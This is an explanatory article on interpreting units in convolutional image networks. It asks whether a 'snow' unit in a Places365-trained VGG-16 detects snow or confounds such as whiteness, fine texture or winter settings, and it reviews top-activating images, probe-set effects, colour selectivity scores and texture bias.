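# Does this filter detect snow? Colour and texture confounds in reading the units of convolutional networks

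## What is claimed when someone says that a filter detects snow?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that classifies images by passing each one through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. A training procedure finds the numbers used in that arithmetic by adjusting them over many labelled examples until the network's answers improve. The trained network may classify very well without any explanation of how it does so, so researchers examine it piece by piece and try to work out what each piece responds to. The pieces are often filters, which are small sets of learned weights. Researchers report that one filter detects dogs, another wheels, and another snow.

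The claim that a filter detects snow can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for the others.

### From a patch of pixels to a number

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a grey photograph each pixel has one number, its brightness, which can run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A filter in the first layer takes a small patch of this grid, multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and then adds one more constant, the bias. If the total is negative, a last step called rectification replaces it with zero. Here is an invented filter with a bias of −7, laid over nine pixels of snow:

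| Pixels | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0.9   0.8   0.9 | 1   1   1 |
| 0.9   0.9   0.8 | 1   2   1 |
| 0.8   0.9   0.9 | 1   1   1 |

On the snow patch, the eight outer pixels contribute 6.9 and the centre pixel, which counts double, contributes 1.8, for a total of 8.7. Adding the bias of −7 leaves 1.7. Nine pixels of dark asphalt at 0.3 each total 3.0, or −4.0 with the bias, so the filter outputs zero. A whitewashed wall at an even 0.9 gives 2.0, slightly more than the snow. People would call this a brightness filter if they saw only its weights, but might well call it a snow filter if they saw only snowy photographs to which it responds.

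The filter slides across the image and repeats the calculation at every position. The results form a grid, called the activation map, with high numbers wherever the patch matched the weights. A layer contains many filters, each of which produces one such map, or channel, and the filters in the next layer take all the channels as input. A filter together with its output is a unit, which many papers call a "neuron".

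### How much of the picture reaches one unit

Nine pixels are rarely enough to tell snow from paint. Units in later layers use far more of the photograph, because each of their inputs is already computed from a patch of an earlier layer. A unit's receptive field is the region of the photograph that can affect one number on its map.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built the VGG family of networks around 3×3 filters and pointed out that two stacked layers cover 5×5 pixels and three cover 7×7. After every two or three layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2×2 block of a map, so one step across the map then spans twice as many pixels of the photograph. VGG-16, the version with sixteen layers of weights, has thirteen convolutional layers. A unit in the last of these has a receptive field of 196×196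 pixels, about three quarters of the area of the 224×224 photograph.

Most of that region has little effect on the unit's output, though. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels have far more paths through the layers to the output than pixels near the edge. Their proofs concern simplified networks, but measurements on a trained network are consistent with them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, took an older and shallower network that classifies scenes, placed a small square over each test picture at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much a unit's output changed. At the last pooling layer, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide, while the measured field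 averaged 72 pixels.

If VGG-16 behaves similarly, a unit in its last convolutional layer depends mainly on a region much smaller than the full 196 pixels. That region can still include both part of a ski slope and the trees beside it, so the unit's response may not come from the snow alone.

### The snow unit

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, looked for the visual concept that best matched each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. The makers of Places365 had trained the network to classify scenes using that dataset's 1.8 million photographs, each labelled with one of 365 categories, such as ski resort, runway or airfield. On photographs held back from training, the network picks the right category 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for guessing.

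The training labels name scenes, not the objects in them, but many units in the last layer matched objects such as airplanes, heads and trees. Bau and colleagues labelled one unit "snow" by comparing its activation map with the output of a second network that marks where snow lies in a picture. This unit is one of the four whose removal most damaged the recognition of ski resorts. They write that these four units "detect snow, mountains, houses, and trees."

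The claim that the unit detects snow may be correct. No published result shows that it instead detects some colour or texture. But "snow" could accurately describe the pictures that excite the unit without accurately describing what in them excites it.

### Top-activating images

Reading the weights of the invented filter above showed what it detects, but this does not work for a filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Such a filter has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, and each multiplies the output of an earlier unit whose meaning is just as obscure. Researchers therefore look at how the filter behaves instead.

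Researchers choose a collection of images, the probe set, and run it through the network. For each image, they reduce the unit's activation map to a single number, commonly its peak. They keep the images with the highest numbers, called the unit's top-activating images, and someone looks for what these have in common.

Zhou and colleagues had people label what units respond to, using a probe set of about 200,000 pictures, roughly half of them scenes and half single objects. For each unit, they took the 60 pictures with the strongest response, cropped each to the region that produced the response, and showed them to paid workers online. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked any pictures that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, which ranged from simple elements and colours ("blue") through textures and surfaces to objects and whole scenes ("kitchen").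 To catch careless work, the researchers included three pictures with strongly negative scores, which the workers had to reject. A unit's precision is the share of its pictures that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and the researchers counted only those units in their tallies of colours, textures and objects.

Bau and colleagues print five such pictures beside each of the labelled units they illustrate. Software now does much of the naming that the paid workers did, but *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling methods still typically rely on highly activating examples. It adds that the labels are often broad or misleading because they reflect "dominant but incidental visual factors".

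### Four claims in one sentence

Someone who says "this unit detects snow" may be claiming any or all of the following.

1. The unit responds to snow. Show the network a snowy picture and the unit's output goes up.
2. It stays quiet without snow. Pictures of walls, clouds, paper and sand leave its output low.
3. It responds to snow of any tint, grain and setting: blue in shadow or orange at dusk, powder or crust, on a mountain or on the roof of a parked car.
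4. The network uses it as evidence of snow. Later layers take the output in, and it moves the final answer in the way that the presence of snow should.

Top-activating images are direct evidence only about whether the unit responds to snow, and they cover only its strongest responses. Sixty pictures out of 200,000 are 0.03% of the probe set. They do not show how many white walls rank slightly lower, or how many snowy pictures rank at the bottom. They show the kind of snow that activates the unit most strongly, which may be one kind among many. They also do not show how later layers use the unit's activation.

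The images that activate a unit most strongly can nearly all show one thing, even if the unit responds weakly or not at all to other images of it. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found an example with butterflies instead of snow in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, mostly kinds of object or animal. One unit looked like a Monarch butterfly detector because 98% of its 60 top-activating images were Monarchs. But those 59 images were among 1,241 Monarchs tested, which were spread across the whole range of the unit's output, and 72 of them produced no output at all.

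Lowering the threshold catches more Monarchs but also more pictures of other things. At the threshold that gave the best balance between hits and false alarms, more than 99% of the pictures above it were not Monarchs. This figure is high partly because Monarchs made up fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the photographs. A unit that responded wrongly to 1% of the other pictures would produce about 7,200 false alarms, against at most 1,241 Monarchs. A unit's score on this measure therefore depends heavily on how rare its subject is in the probe set, and the same would be true for snow. The Monarch pictures that produced zero output are harder to explain this way. Gale and colleagues conclude that such units respond to "some (unknown) features that are weakly correlated with an object category".

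The butterfly unit is in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, so strictly speaking it is not a convolutional filter. Gale and colleagues also examined a unit much more like the snow unit, in a VGG-16 trained on Places365 photographs. Earlier work had identified this unit as that network's best match for "bus". Buses raised its output on average, but the images that activated it most fell short of the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required.

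Some units do better, such as the one Bau and colleagues labelled "airplane", which is in the same layer as the snow unit. They tested it on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training. A simple cut-off on the unit's peak output separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This is evidence that the unit responds to airplanes and mostly does not respond without them. Top-activating images could not have shown this, because they leave out the rest of the unit's responses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a survey of 19 ways to score a unit's label, lists scoring on highly activating inputs alone among the methods that fail simple sanity checks.

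### What else the unit could be responding to

Snow is a harder case than a butterfly or an airplane because it has hardly any shape of its own. Shape means outlines and the arrangement of parts, and snow mostly follows the outline of whatever lies under it. In a photograph, snow is recognisable largely by its colour, texture and setting. Colour covers hue, saturation and lightness, so white is a colour. Texture is the repeated fine-scale pattern of a surface, including the extreme case of almost no pattern, as in a smooth snowfield. Setting is the rest of the scene, such as slopes, firs and people in thick coats.

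Each of these can be a confound, a property that occurs together with what the label names and could produce the response by itself. This leaves five candidate labels for the snow unit.

| Label | What the unit would be responding to |
|---|---|
| White | Light surfaces with little or no hue, whether snow, paint or paper |
| Bright | High lightness in any hue, which takes in sunlit sand and lamps |
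| Smooth or fine-grained | Surfaces with very little pattern, or very small pattern, in any colour |
| Winter scene | The surroundings in which snow usually appears, with or without the snow |
| Snow | Snow in its various colours, textures and settings, and little else |

Labels of several of these kinds can appear in the same layer. In a listing that MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published for a different scene network, two units in one layer carry the label "snow", two "mountain snowy" and one "white". The evidence for all five labels is thin, because the units' scores fall below the cut-off that the listing uses to count a unit as covering a concept.

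The candidates can also combine. A unit might respond to white only where the surface is also fine-grained, or to brightness only in the lower half of an outdoor view, and neither response has a simple name. A unit that responds to colour and texture can still be a snow detector, since every unit's response depends only on pixels. Whether it is one depends on whether the combination it responds to still occurs with snow when the light, the surface and the surroundings change, and whether that combination also occurs in pictures without snow.

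## Why can top images that all show snow leave the label undecided?

Suppose the nine images that activate a unit most strongly all show snow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proves that rating top images against a label measures only how often the concept accompanies high activation. To justify the label "snow", a viewer also needs to know how strongly the unit responds to white walls, paper and clouds, which pictures of snow can reveal only indirectly. If the whitest pictures in the collection are mostly of snow, a unit that responds only to white can have the same kind of top images as one that detects snow.

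### What nine snowy pictures are worth

An invented example shows how weak the evidence can be. A probe set contains many thousands of photographs, and 90 of the 100 whitest show snow. The other ten show things like a whitewashed wall, a wedding dress and a sheet of paper. The unit might be an ideal snow detector, which responds only to snow, so its top nine images always show it. Or it might be a pure whiteness detector, whose top nine are the nine whitest images. If the exact order of the 100 whitest has nothing to do with snow, those nine are in effect a random draw from the 100.

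The first image in the draw shows snow with probability 90/100. If it does, 89 of the remaining 99 show snow, then 88 of 98, and so on. The probability that all nine show snow is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × … × 82/92 ≈ 0.37.

The ideal snow unit produces nine snow scenes every time, and the whiteness unit does so about 37% of the time. The nine images therefore favour "snow" over "white" by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.37, or about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean that they didn't help in choosing between the two. If 99 of the 100 whitest images show snow, the whiteness unit produces nine snow scenes unless the draw includes the one exception. The probability of nine snow scenes is then 0.91, and the ratio falls to about 1.1.

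Looking at more images helps, but how much depends on the collection. The table gives the odds in favour of "snow" when every displayed image shows snow.

| Top images on display | 90 of the 100 whitest show snow | 99 of the 100 whitest show snow |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 9 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 10.5 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 60 | about 20,000 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

The ratio of 20,000 to 1 makes the 60 images that Zhou and colleagues used look decisive, but it applies only if viewers reject the label at the first picture without snow. In the 90-in-100 collection, about 54 of a pure whiteness unit's top 60 images would show snow. That is 90%, so the unit would easily pass as a snow unit under their 75% rule. If all of the 100 whitest images show snow, the ratio stays at exactly 1 however many of them the viewer looks at.

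The random draw is also an assumption. If fresh snow in sunlight is whiter than paint or paper, snow images will be concentrated at the top of the whiteness ranking and the ratio will be closer to 1. The calculation also compares only "snow" with "white". A unit that responds to winter scenes would have snowy top images almost every time, so nine pictures of snow are little evidence against that label.

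### What the viewer believed beforehand

The probability that the unit detects snow depends on both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds, the odds a well-informed person would have given before seeing any images. Bayes' rule multiplies the two. If snow units and whiteness units are equally common in the layer, a ratio of 2.7 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance that the unit detects snow. If whiteness units are four times as common, the odds are 2.7 to 4 and the chance is 40%. With the weaker ratio of 1.1, the same two priors give 52% and 22%.

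A trustworthy prior is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues counted how many units in each layer matched colours and how many matched objects, but their workers named the units by looking at top images. Using those counts as the prior would mean assuming that top images can distinguish a colour from an object of that colour, which is the point in dispute.

### Selecting for high activation

Real units rarely respond to just one property, which makes top images even more misleading. A unit might add one point each for a white surface, a fine grain and a slope against the sky. A snowy mountainside then scores three, while a finely plastered white wall and a sand dune each score two. If the probe set includes enough snowy mountainsides, they fill the top of the ranking. Every top image then shows snow, although snow as such adds nothing to the unit's output. The unit still passes two thirds of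 its maximum output to later layers when the image shows the wall or the dune.

The images that activate a unit most strongly are those that contain everything that excites it at once. In photographs, white, fine grain and slopes occur together mostly in snow. Images with only some of these properties would help show which ones the unit responds to, but their activations are middling, so nobody looks at them.

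*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) demonstrates this with a model that had learned a known bias. The most strongly activating examples did not reveal the bias, but examples from the middle of the range did. The middle range can also include pictures that break the learned association, and further training on such pictures improved the model on the groups it had been getting wrong. This shows that top images can fail to reveal a bias, but not how often that happens.

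*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) observes that nearly every method for interpreting units relies on the inputs that excite them most, and proposes also looking at those that inhibit them most. It argues that a supposed banana feature that also activates for duck bills "isn't much of a 'banana' feature at all". Strongly inhibiting images can suggest what a unit computes, even though rectification turns every negative total into zero and later layers therefore receive the same value from strongly and mildly inhibiting images. If a supposed snow unit has its most negative totals on night scenes, that is a reason to suspect that it detects brightness rather than snow.

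Neuroscientists face the same problem with real neurons. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) ran 1.2 million photographs through a model of monkey visual neurons and collected the images that activated each neuron most and least. It argues that the most activating images alone capture only half of what matters for neurons whose response rises gradually across the whole range. Looking only at the top images would lose less for a network unit that outputs zero for nearly every picture. The study also rescaled the images to equal overall strength within the part of the picture each neuron responds to, so that none could rank highly through contrast alone, a correction that ordinary lists of top images lack.

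### The easiest thing to name

If a unit's top nine images all show snow, they also share a colour, a texture and usually a setting. Viewers have to choose one shared property as the label, and they think of "snow" long before "large pale area with a faint grain". But snow being easier to name is not evidence that the unit responds to it.

Labelling software can make the same choice. Bouanani and colleagues describe a unit that responds to cartons but that a labelling program might call "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. In another case, existing methods chose "spider" or "garden spider" for a unit whose top images nearly all contained spiders. "Spider web" was a better label, because the image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web with no spider, and pictures made to match the spider labels did not activate the unit strongly.

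One of their units, in the 101-layer convolutional network ResNet-101, is a closer parallel to snow because its top images share both a colour and a setting. An existing method labelled it "jade green". The researchers' own method gave "miniature golf" when a labelling program suggested extra labels from the strongly activating images alone, and "green court" when the program was also given similar images that activated the unit weakly. The researchers used an image generator to make pictures for each label and compared the unit's average activation on them with its highest activation in the probe set. The average was 4% of that maximum for "jade green", 21% for "miniature golf" and 23% for "green court". Colour alone does not seem to be enough to activate this unit strongly. But even the best label produced less than a quarter of the maximum, so none of the three can be a full description.

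A label can also correctly describe what one feature responds to and fit many other features equally well, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out for language models. Bouanani and colleagues found this problem with images when they asked a vision-language model for three labels for each of 200 features. When the model saw only strongly activating images, its 600 answers contained just 390 different labels. When it also saw similar images that activated the feature weakly, the number rose to 529. The scene network in which two units of one layer are both labelled "snow" may be another example. If those units respond differently to ice, fog or white sand, their shared label doesn't reflect the difference.

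Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, compare looking at such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already had in mind. They also warn of cherry-picking, since a paper has room for only a few units and researchers may pick the tidiest ones without meaning to. They advise readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels. This advice is relevant to snow because nine pictures of snowfields look like a finding even when nobody has tested the unit.

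### What the probe set leaves out

A ranking can only return images from the collection it is run on. If the collection consists of alpine photographs, no whitewashed wall can appear among the top images, however strongly the unit would respond to one. The 90 in 100 in the invented example describes the collection, not the unit, and could be 20 or 100 with another collection. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also identifies data coverage as a limit on interpreting units from real images.

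The best-known demonstration of how much this can matter involves a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the model's last layer, which represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. Their 624,712 sentences came from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

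The top sentences for neuron 221 of the same model differed across three collections of text. In the Quora collection, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had looked at only one collection could have named the neuron confidently, but the name would have been quite different depending on the collection.

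To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues made sets of ten sentences and had two people look for a shared pattern in each. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, and in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of the 768 numbers. A shared pattern in a neuron's top sentences therefore did not show that the neuron was more meaningful to study than an arbitrary mixture. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

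The annotators also found patterns in random sentences. Both did so in 4 of the 29 random sets, and one of the two did so in another 11, so at least one person saw a pattern in about half of the sets. The annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they found, from about 0.6 per set to 1.6.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to such errors and partly to how the model arranges sentences. If each list of 768 numbers is treated as a point in space, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The points furthest out in a given direction are therefore often neighbours, and so have something in common, whatever that direction stands for. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has its own cluster of neighbours at the far end.

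Some patterns were real, though. As a neuron's value rose, certain words became steadily more or less common. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within any one collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Some directions therefore do keep their meaning across all four collections, but top sentences from a single collection are a poor way to find them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues experimented on one language model and left images to later work, so their result bears on the snow unit only by analogy. If a scene network represents snowy photographs as close neighbours, a unit's top images could all show snow because of some other property the photographs share.

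Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested a case much closer to the snow unit. They took an 18-layer convolutional network trained on Places365, the same scene photographs used to train the snow unit's network. They labelled 123 of its units twice, once with the 19,733 labelled images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 of Pascal. Both times they used Network Dissection, which automatically assigns each unit the concept whose outlined regions in the images best overlap the unit's strong activations.

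Of the 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. Another was "washer" or "bicycle", and a third "tent" or "bus". Ramaswamy and colleagues used a fairly loose standard of similarity. They counted a unit's labels as agreeing even when one collection gave "runway" and the other "airplane", which are a setting and a thing found in it. "Winter scene" and "snow" differ in the same way, and for the snow unit that would be a serious disagreement.

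Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the labels changed because the collections contain different things in different proportions. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Another possibility is that some units respond to several unrelated things, and each collection brings out a different one. However, they found that the label from one collection usually scored below the method's normal cut-off in the other. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a label can also score low when its subject is rare. The result comes from one network and one labelling method, which doesn't use people looking at top images, but it shows that nearly half of a scene network's labels can depend on which reasonable probe set the researcher uses.

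Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the training data. This is good advice for learning how a unit behaves on ordinary scenes, but it does little to separate snow from white. If snow and white nearly always occurred together in training, a probe set that resembles the training data will also have few pictures of one without the other. With so few of these pictures in training, a white detector could have served as a snow detector.

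Later work lets researchers partly measure how much a unit's label depends on the probe set. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) draw 100 new probe sets at random from the original, allowing repeated images, and label the unit with each. They report the group of most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If the group contains both "snow" and "white", the evidence leaves the label undecided.

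They also prove how far a label's measured score can lie from its true score. When the score is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, the error for every candidate label is at most

√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of images, m the number of candidate labels and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and a risk of 5%, the error is at most about 0.023. Now suppose that "snow" and "white" apply to the same pictures except for 1 in 100. Their true accuracies can then differ by no more than 0.01, which is less than the possible error. Making the error small enough to guarantee the right choice between them, even at that largest difference, would take more than 200,000 images. The bound is cautious, and fewer may do in practice, but nearly all of those images would be ones on which the two labels agree and which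 therefore do nothing to separate them.

The proof also assumes that the images are independent draws from one source. Resampling tests whether the label depends on which images were drawn, but it cannot add a kind of image that the source lacks, so 100 new draws from a collection of alpine photographs would probably give "snow" 100 times. Yan and colleagues warn of a unit in an X-ray model that seems to detect lung opacity but actually responds to the markings of a particular hospital. If every X-ray with lung opacity in the probe set came from that hospital, resampling would give the same wrong label every time.

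### What top images are good for

Top images are still useful. They take little compute, since one pass of the probe set through the network ranks the pictures for all 512 units of a layer, and nobody has to outline or name anything in them. They also show something the unit responds to in ordinary photographs, so a viewer does not have to interpret an artificial pattern.

Top images are mainly useful for narrowing down the possible labels. Nine snow scenes do little to separate "snow" from "white", but they make "airplane", "kitchen" and "red" very poor candidates. This leaves a short list of properties that go with snow, which a researcher can design tests for. Despite their criticism, Morcos and Leavitt defend this use. They call intuition essential for building understanding and argue that an interpretability method need not test a hypothesis itself if it produces one that other methods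 can test.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge how selective each unit was from the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. The paper also varied the number of images to see whether the results changed, and checked the method with a separate prediction task on held-out data.

The most useful top image may be one without snow. A whitewashed wall in seventh place rules out an ideal snow unit and suggests testing "white" next, whereas another snowfield would have added almost nothing. Looking for such a picture also takes little extra work, because the images are already ranked. In the invented collection, a pure whiteness unit has a 63% chance of showing at least one picture without snow among its top nine, and a 90% chance among its top 20.

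## How far do convolutional networks rely on colour and texture?

Nine pictures of snow are weaker evidence that a unit detects snow if many units in scene networks respond to white or to fine grain. Some researchers have studied how much a whole network relies on colour or texture by editing photographs, for example by removing the colour, and counting how many more mistakes it makes. Others measure individual units.

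The whole-network results are better known, but we can infer little from them about any particular unit. If a network makes twice as many mistakes on grey photographs, some of its units must respond to hue, but the snow unit need not be one of them. A network that stays accurate on grey photographs may still have colour units, because other units can compensate when those lose their input.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) cite a classifier that other researchers described in 2016, which told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. This finding is about the classifier's answers, so it does not show that any unit inside detected snow. Pale ground of any kind might have had the same effect.

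### What a network loses without colour

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) tested VGG-M, a smaller relative of VGG-16 with five convolutional layers, trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On a subset of these photographs, its top prediction was wrong 27.50% of the time in colour and 51.12% of the time in greyscale. The correct category was missing from its top five predictions 10.14% of the time in colour and 26.37% of the time in greyscale. Rafegas and colleagues concluded that there was no basis for the belief, held by many in computer vision, that networks could do without colour.

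Two other experiments found much smaller losses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) reports that four networks recognised greyscale versions of 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds about as well as the originals. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that a standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, kept 92% of its accuracy in greyscale. The figures for VGG-M work out at 67% by the same measure.

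The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Geirhos and Burgert both used 16 broad categories, such as "bird" and "car", so a network that can't distinguish bird species in greyscale can still answer "bird" correctly. Both also chose mainly pictures that networks recognised correctly or confidently, which excluded harder pictures where colour might have helped. VGG-M had learned from colour photographs, so some of its extra mistakes may have occurred because grey photographs were unfamiliar, not because they lacked colour information.

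How much a network relies on colour therefore depends on what it has to tell apart. The snow unit's network has to tell scenes apart, so neither the 16-category results nor the 1,000-category result necessarily applies to it.

### A colour score for single units

Rafegas and colleagues also gave each unit of VGG-M a score, the colour selectivity index. They calculated it from the unit's top-activating images in four steps.

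1. Take up to 100 image patches that activate the unit most strongly, each cropped to the unit's receptive field.
2. Average the patches pixel by pixel, giving more weight to those with higher activation. If the patches share a colour, it survives the averaging. If their colours differ, the average comes out greyish.
3. Plot the colour of every pixel of the averaged patch as a point in a three-dimensional space. One axis, the intensity axis, runs from black through grey to white. The other two carry hue, roughly red against green and blue against yellow.
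4. Find the direction in which the points are most spread out, counting pixels more heavily where the original patches agreed. This direction is the main colour axis of the averaged patch.

The index is the angle between the main colour axis **v** and the intensity axis **b**, measured in degrees and divided by 90:

α = (1/90) · arccos( **b** · **v** / (‖**b**‖ ‖**v**‖) )

A score of 0 means the averaged patch varies only in lightness, and 1 means it varies only in hue and saturation.

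Invented patches with two colours each show how this works, because their main colour axis is the line from one colour to the other. The table gives each colour as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. We assume that the three axes are scaled so that angles are the same as in ordinary red-green-blue coordinates.

| Averaged patch | First colour | Second colour | Angle | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
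| White snow and dark rock | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0° | 0 |
| Sunlit snow and bluish shadow | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 | 20° | 0.22 |
| White snow and blue sky | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.90 | 33° | 0.37 |
| Red flower and grey wall | 0.80, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 71° | 0.78 |

Rafegas and colleagues counted 40% of the units in the first convolutional layer of VGG-M as colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers, where these units still have a marked colour in their top images. The 20% figure is the most relevant to the snow unit, which is in the last convolutional layer of a different network, although VGG-M was trained to recognise objects and not scenes.

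A high score does not show that colour causes the response. The score is calculated only from a unit's top images, so a unit that recognised ladybirds entirely by their spots and outline would still have a red averaged patch. Rafegas and colleagues found a unit in the last convolutional layer whose top images were mostly ladybirds. They also scored units by how few categories their top 100 images came from, and for more than half of the units in that layer, it was fewer than about 40 of the 1,000 categories. When a unit's top images share both a category and a colour, neither score can show which of the two the unit responds to.

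### Why a whiteness unit scores near zero

The index fails in the opposite direction for snow. White lies on the intensity axis, so a unit that responded only to white would have an averaged patch in shades of grey and a score near zero. If the averaged patch were perfectly even and white, it would have no main colour axis, and the score would depend on slight leftover variations.

In the table, the patch with a blue sky scores higher than the one with only snow and rock. A unit that responded to winter scenes could therefore count as more colour-selective than one that responded only to white. The index measures hue and saturation, whereas the rival label "white" mostly describes lightness, so the roughly 80% of deeper units that do not count as colour-selective could include many units that respond to whiteness, or none.

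Greyscale photographs have the same problem. The usual conversion replaces a pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness:

brightness = 0.2125 × red + 0.7154 × green + 0.0721 × blue

The three weights add up to 1, so a pixel with equal amounts of red, green and blue does not change. Snow at 0.95 in all three stays at 0.95. A whiteness unit and a true snow detector would both still respond to it, so the test would not separate them.

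Converting an image to greyscale can make other things look more like snow. Pale yellow sand with red, green and blue values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 becomes light grey, with a value of 0.90 in all three channels. A whiteness unit might respond more strongly to the grey sand than to the original, so removing the colour could create new false alarms.

Burgert and colleagues also suppressed colour by randomly swapping a picture's red, green and blue channels. This turns a red car green or blue but leaves white unchanged, because white has equal values in all three channels. Tinting the snow would affect a unit that detects whiteness, but neither this edit nor the previous one does. A network can therefore keep nearly all its accuracy under both edits and still depend heavily on white.

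### White in a network that learned from captions

Later work on CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, did include white. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures and scores how well a text fits a picture. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested a version of CLIP that processes images with a convolutional network. They made 440,000 pictures, each with a simple coloured shape on a plain background, and had CLIP choose among colour names.

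CLIP rarely chose white, grey or black when another colour was present. With a coloured shape on a white, grey or black background, it named the shape's colour 91% of the time. When the shape was white, grey or black and the background was coloured, it named the background colour more than 99% of the time and the shape's colour in fewer than 1 picture in 500, even when the text was about the shape's colour.

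This matters for snow because people use networks like CLIP to label other networks' units. If a labelling program uses CLIP to compare "white" with "snow", "white" may score lower because CLIP seldom links that word to white surfaces. Arias and colleagues did not test this, and their plain shapes are very different from photographs, so their findings are only a reason to check such labels.

Arias and colleagues also measured CLIP's units. They describe the colour selectivity index differently, as the loss of activation when a unit's top 100 patches are turned grey, and attribute this version to a 2018 paper by Rafegas and Vanrell. It is closer to a causal test because it changes the colour and measures the unit's response. A unit that recognises ladybirds by their spots would score low, even though its top images are red. But a unit that responds to white would also score low, because its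 patches were already close to grey. By this measure, Arias and colleagues found somewhat fewer colour-selective units in CLIP than is usual in networks trained to recognise objects.

Their second score does register white. They made another 495,000 pictures, each with a colour name written in coloured letters on a coloured background. For each unit, they took the pictures that activated it most and calculated the share with each colour label, including white, weighting pictures by activation. The early layers contained many units that favoured white, grey or black.

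Such units therefore exist in at least one large network, and the ordinary index could not have identified them. Arias and colleagues link them to the basic shapes and fine detail of the written words, so some may respond to the contrast at the edges of letters rather than to white surfaces. These units are mostly in early layers, whereas the snow unit is in a late one.

### The cue-conflict experiment

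Until the late 2010s, a common explanation was that convolutional networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. By then, several results had suggested that texture mattered more than shape. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two explanations by making pictures that had the shape of one object and the texture of another.

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict pictures. One had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50's top answer for it was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence. The researchers showed the pictures to four networks and to people. Each person saw a picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Across all their experiments, 97 people took part.

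Many pictures were hard to recognise, so the researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases. The networks chose the texture more often than the shape, as the table shows.

| | Answers that followed the shape | Answers that followed the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
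| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

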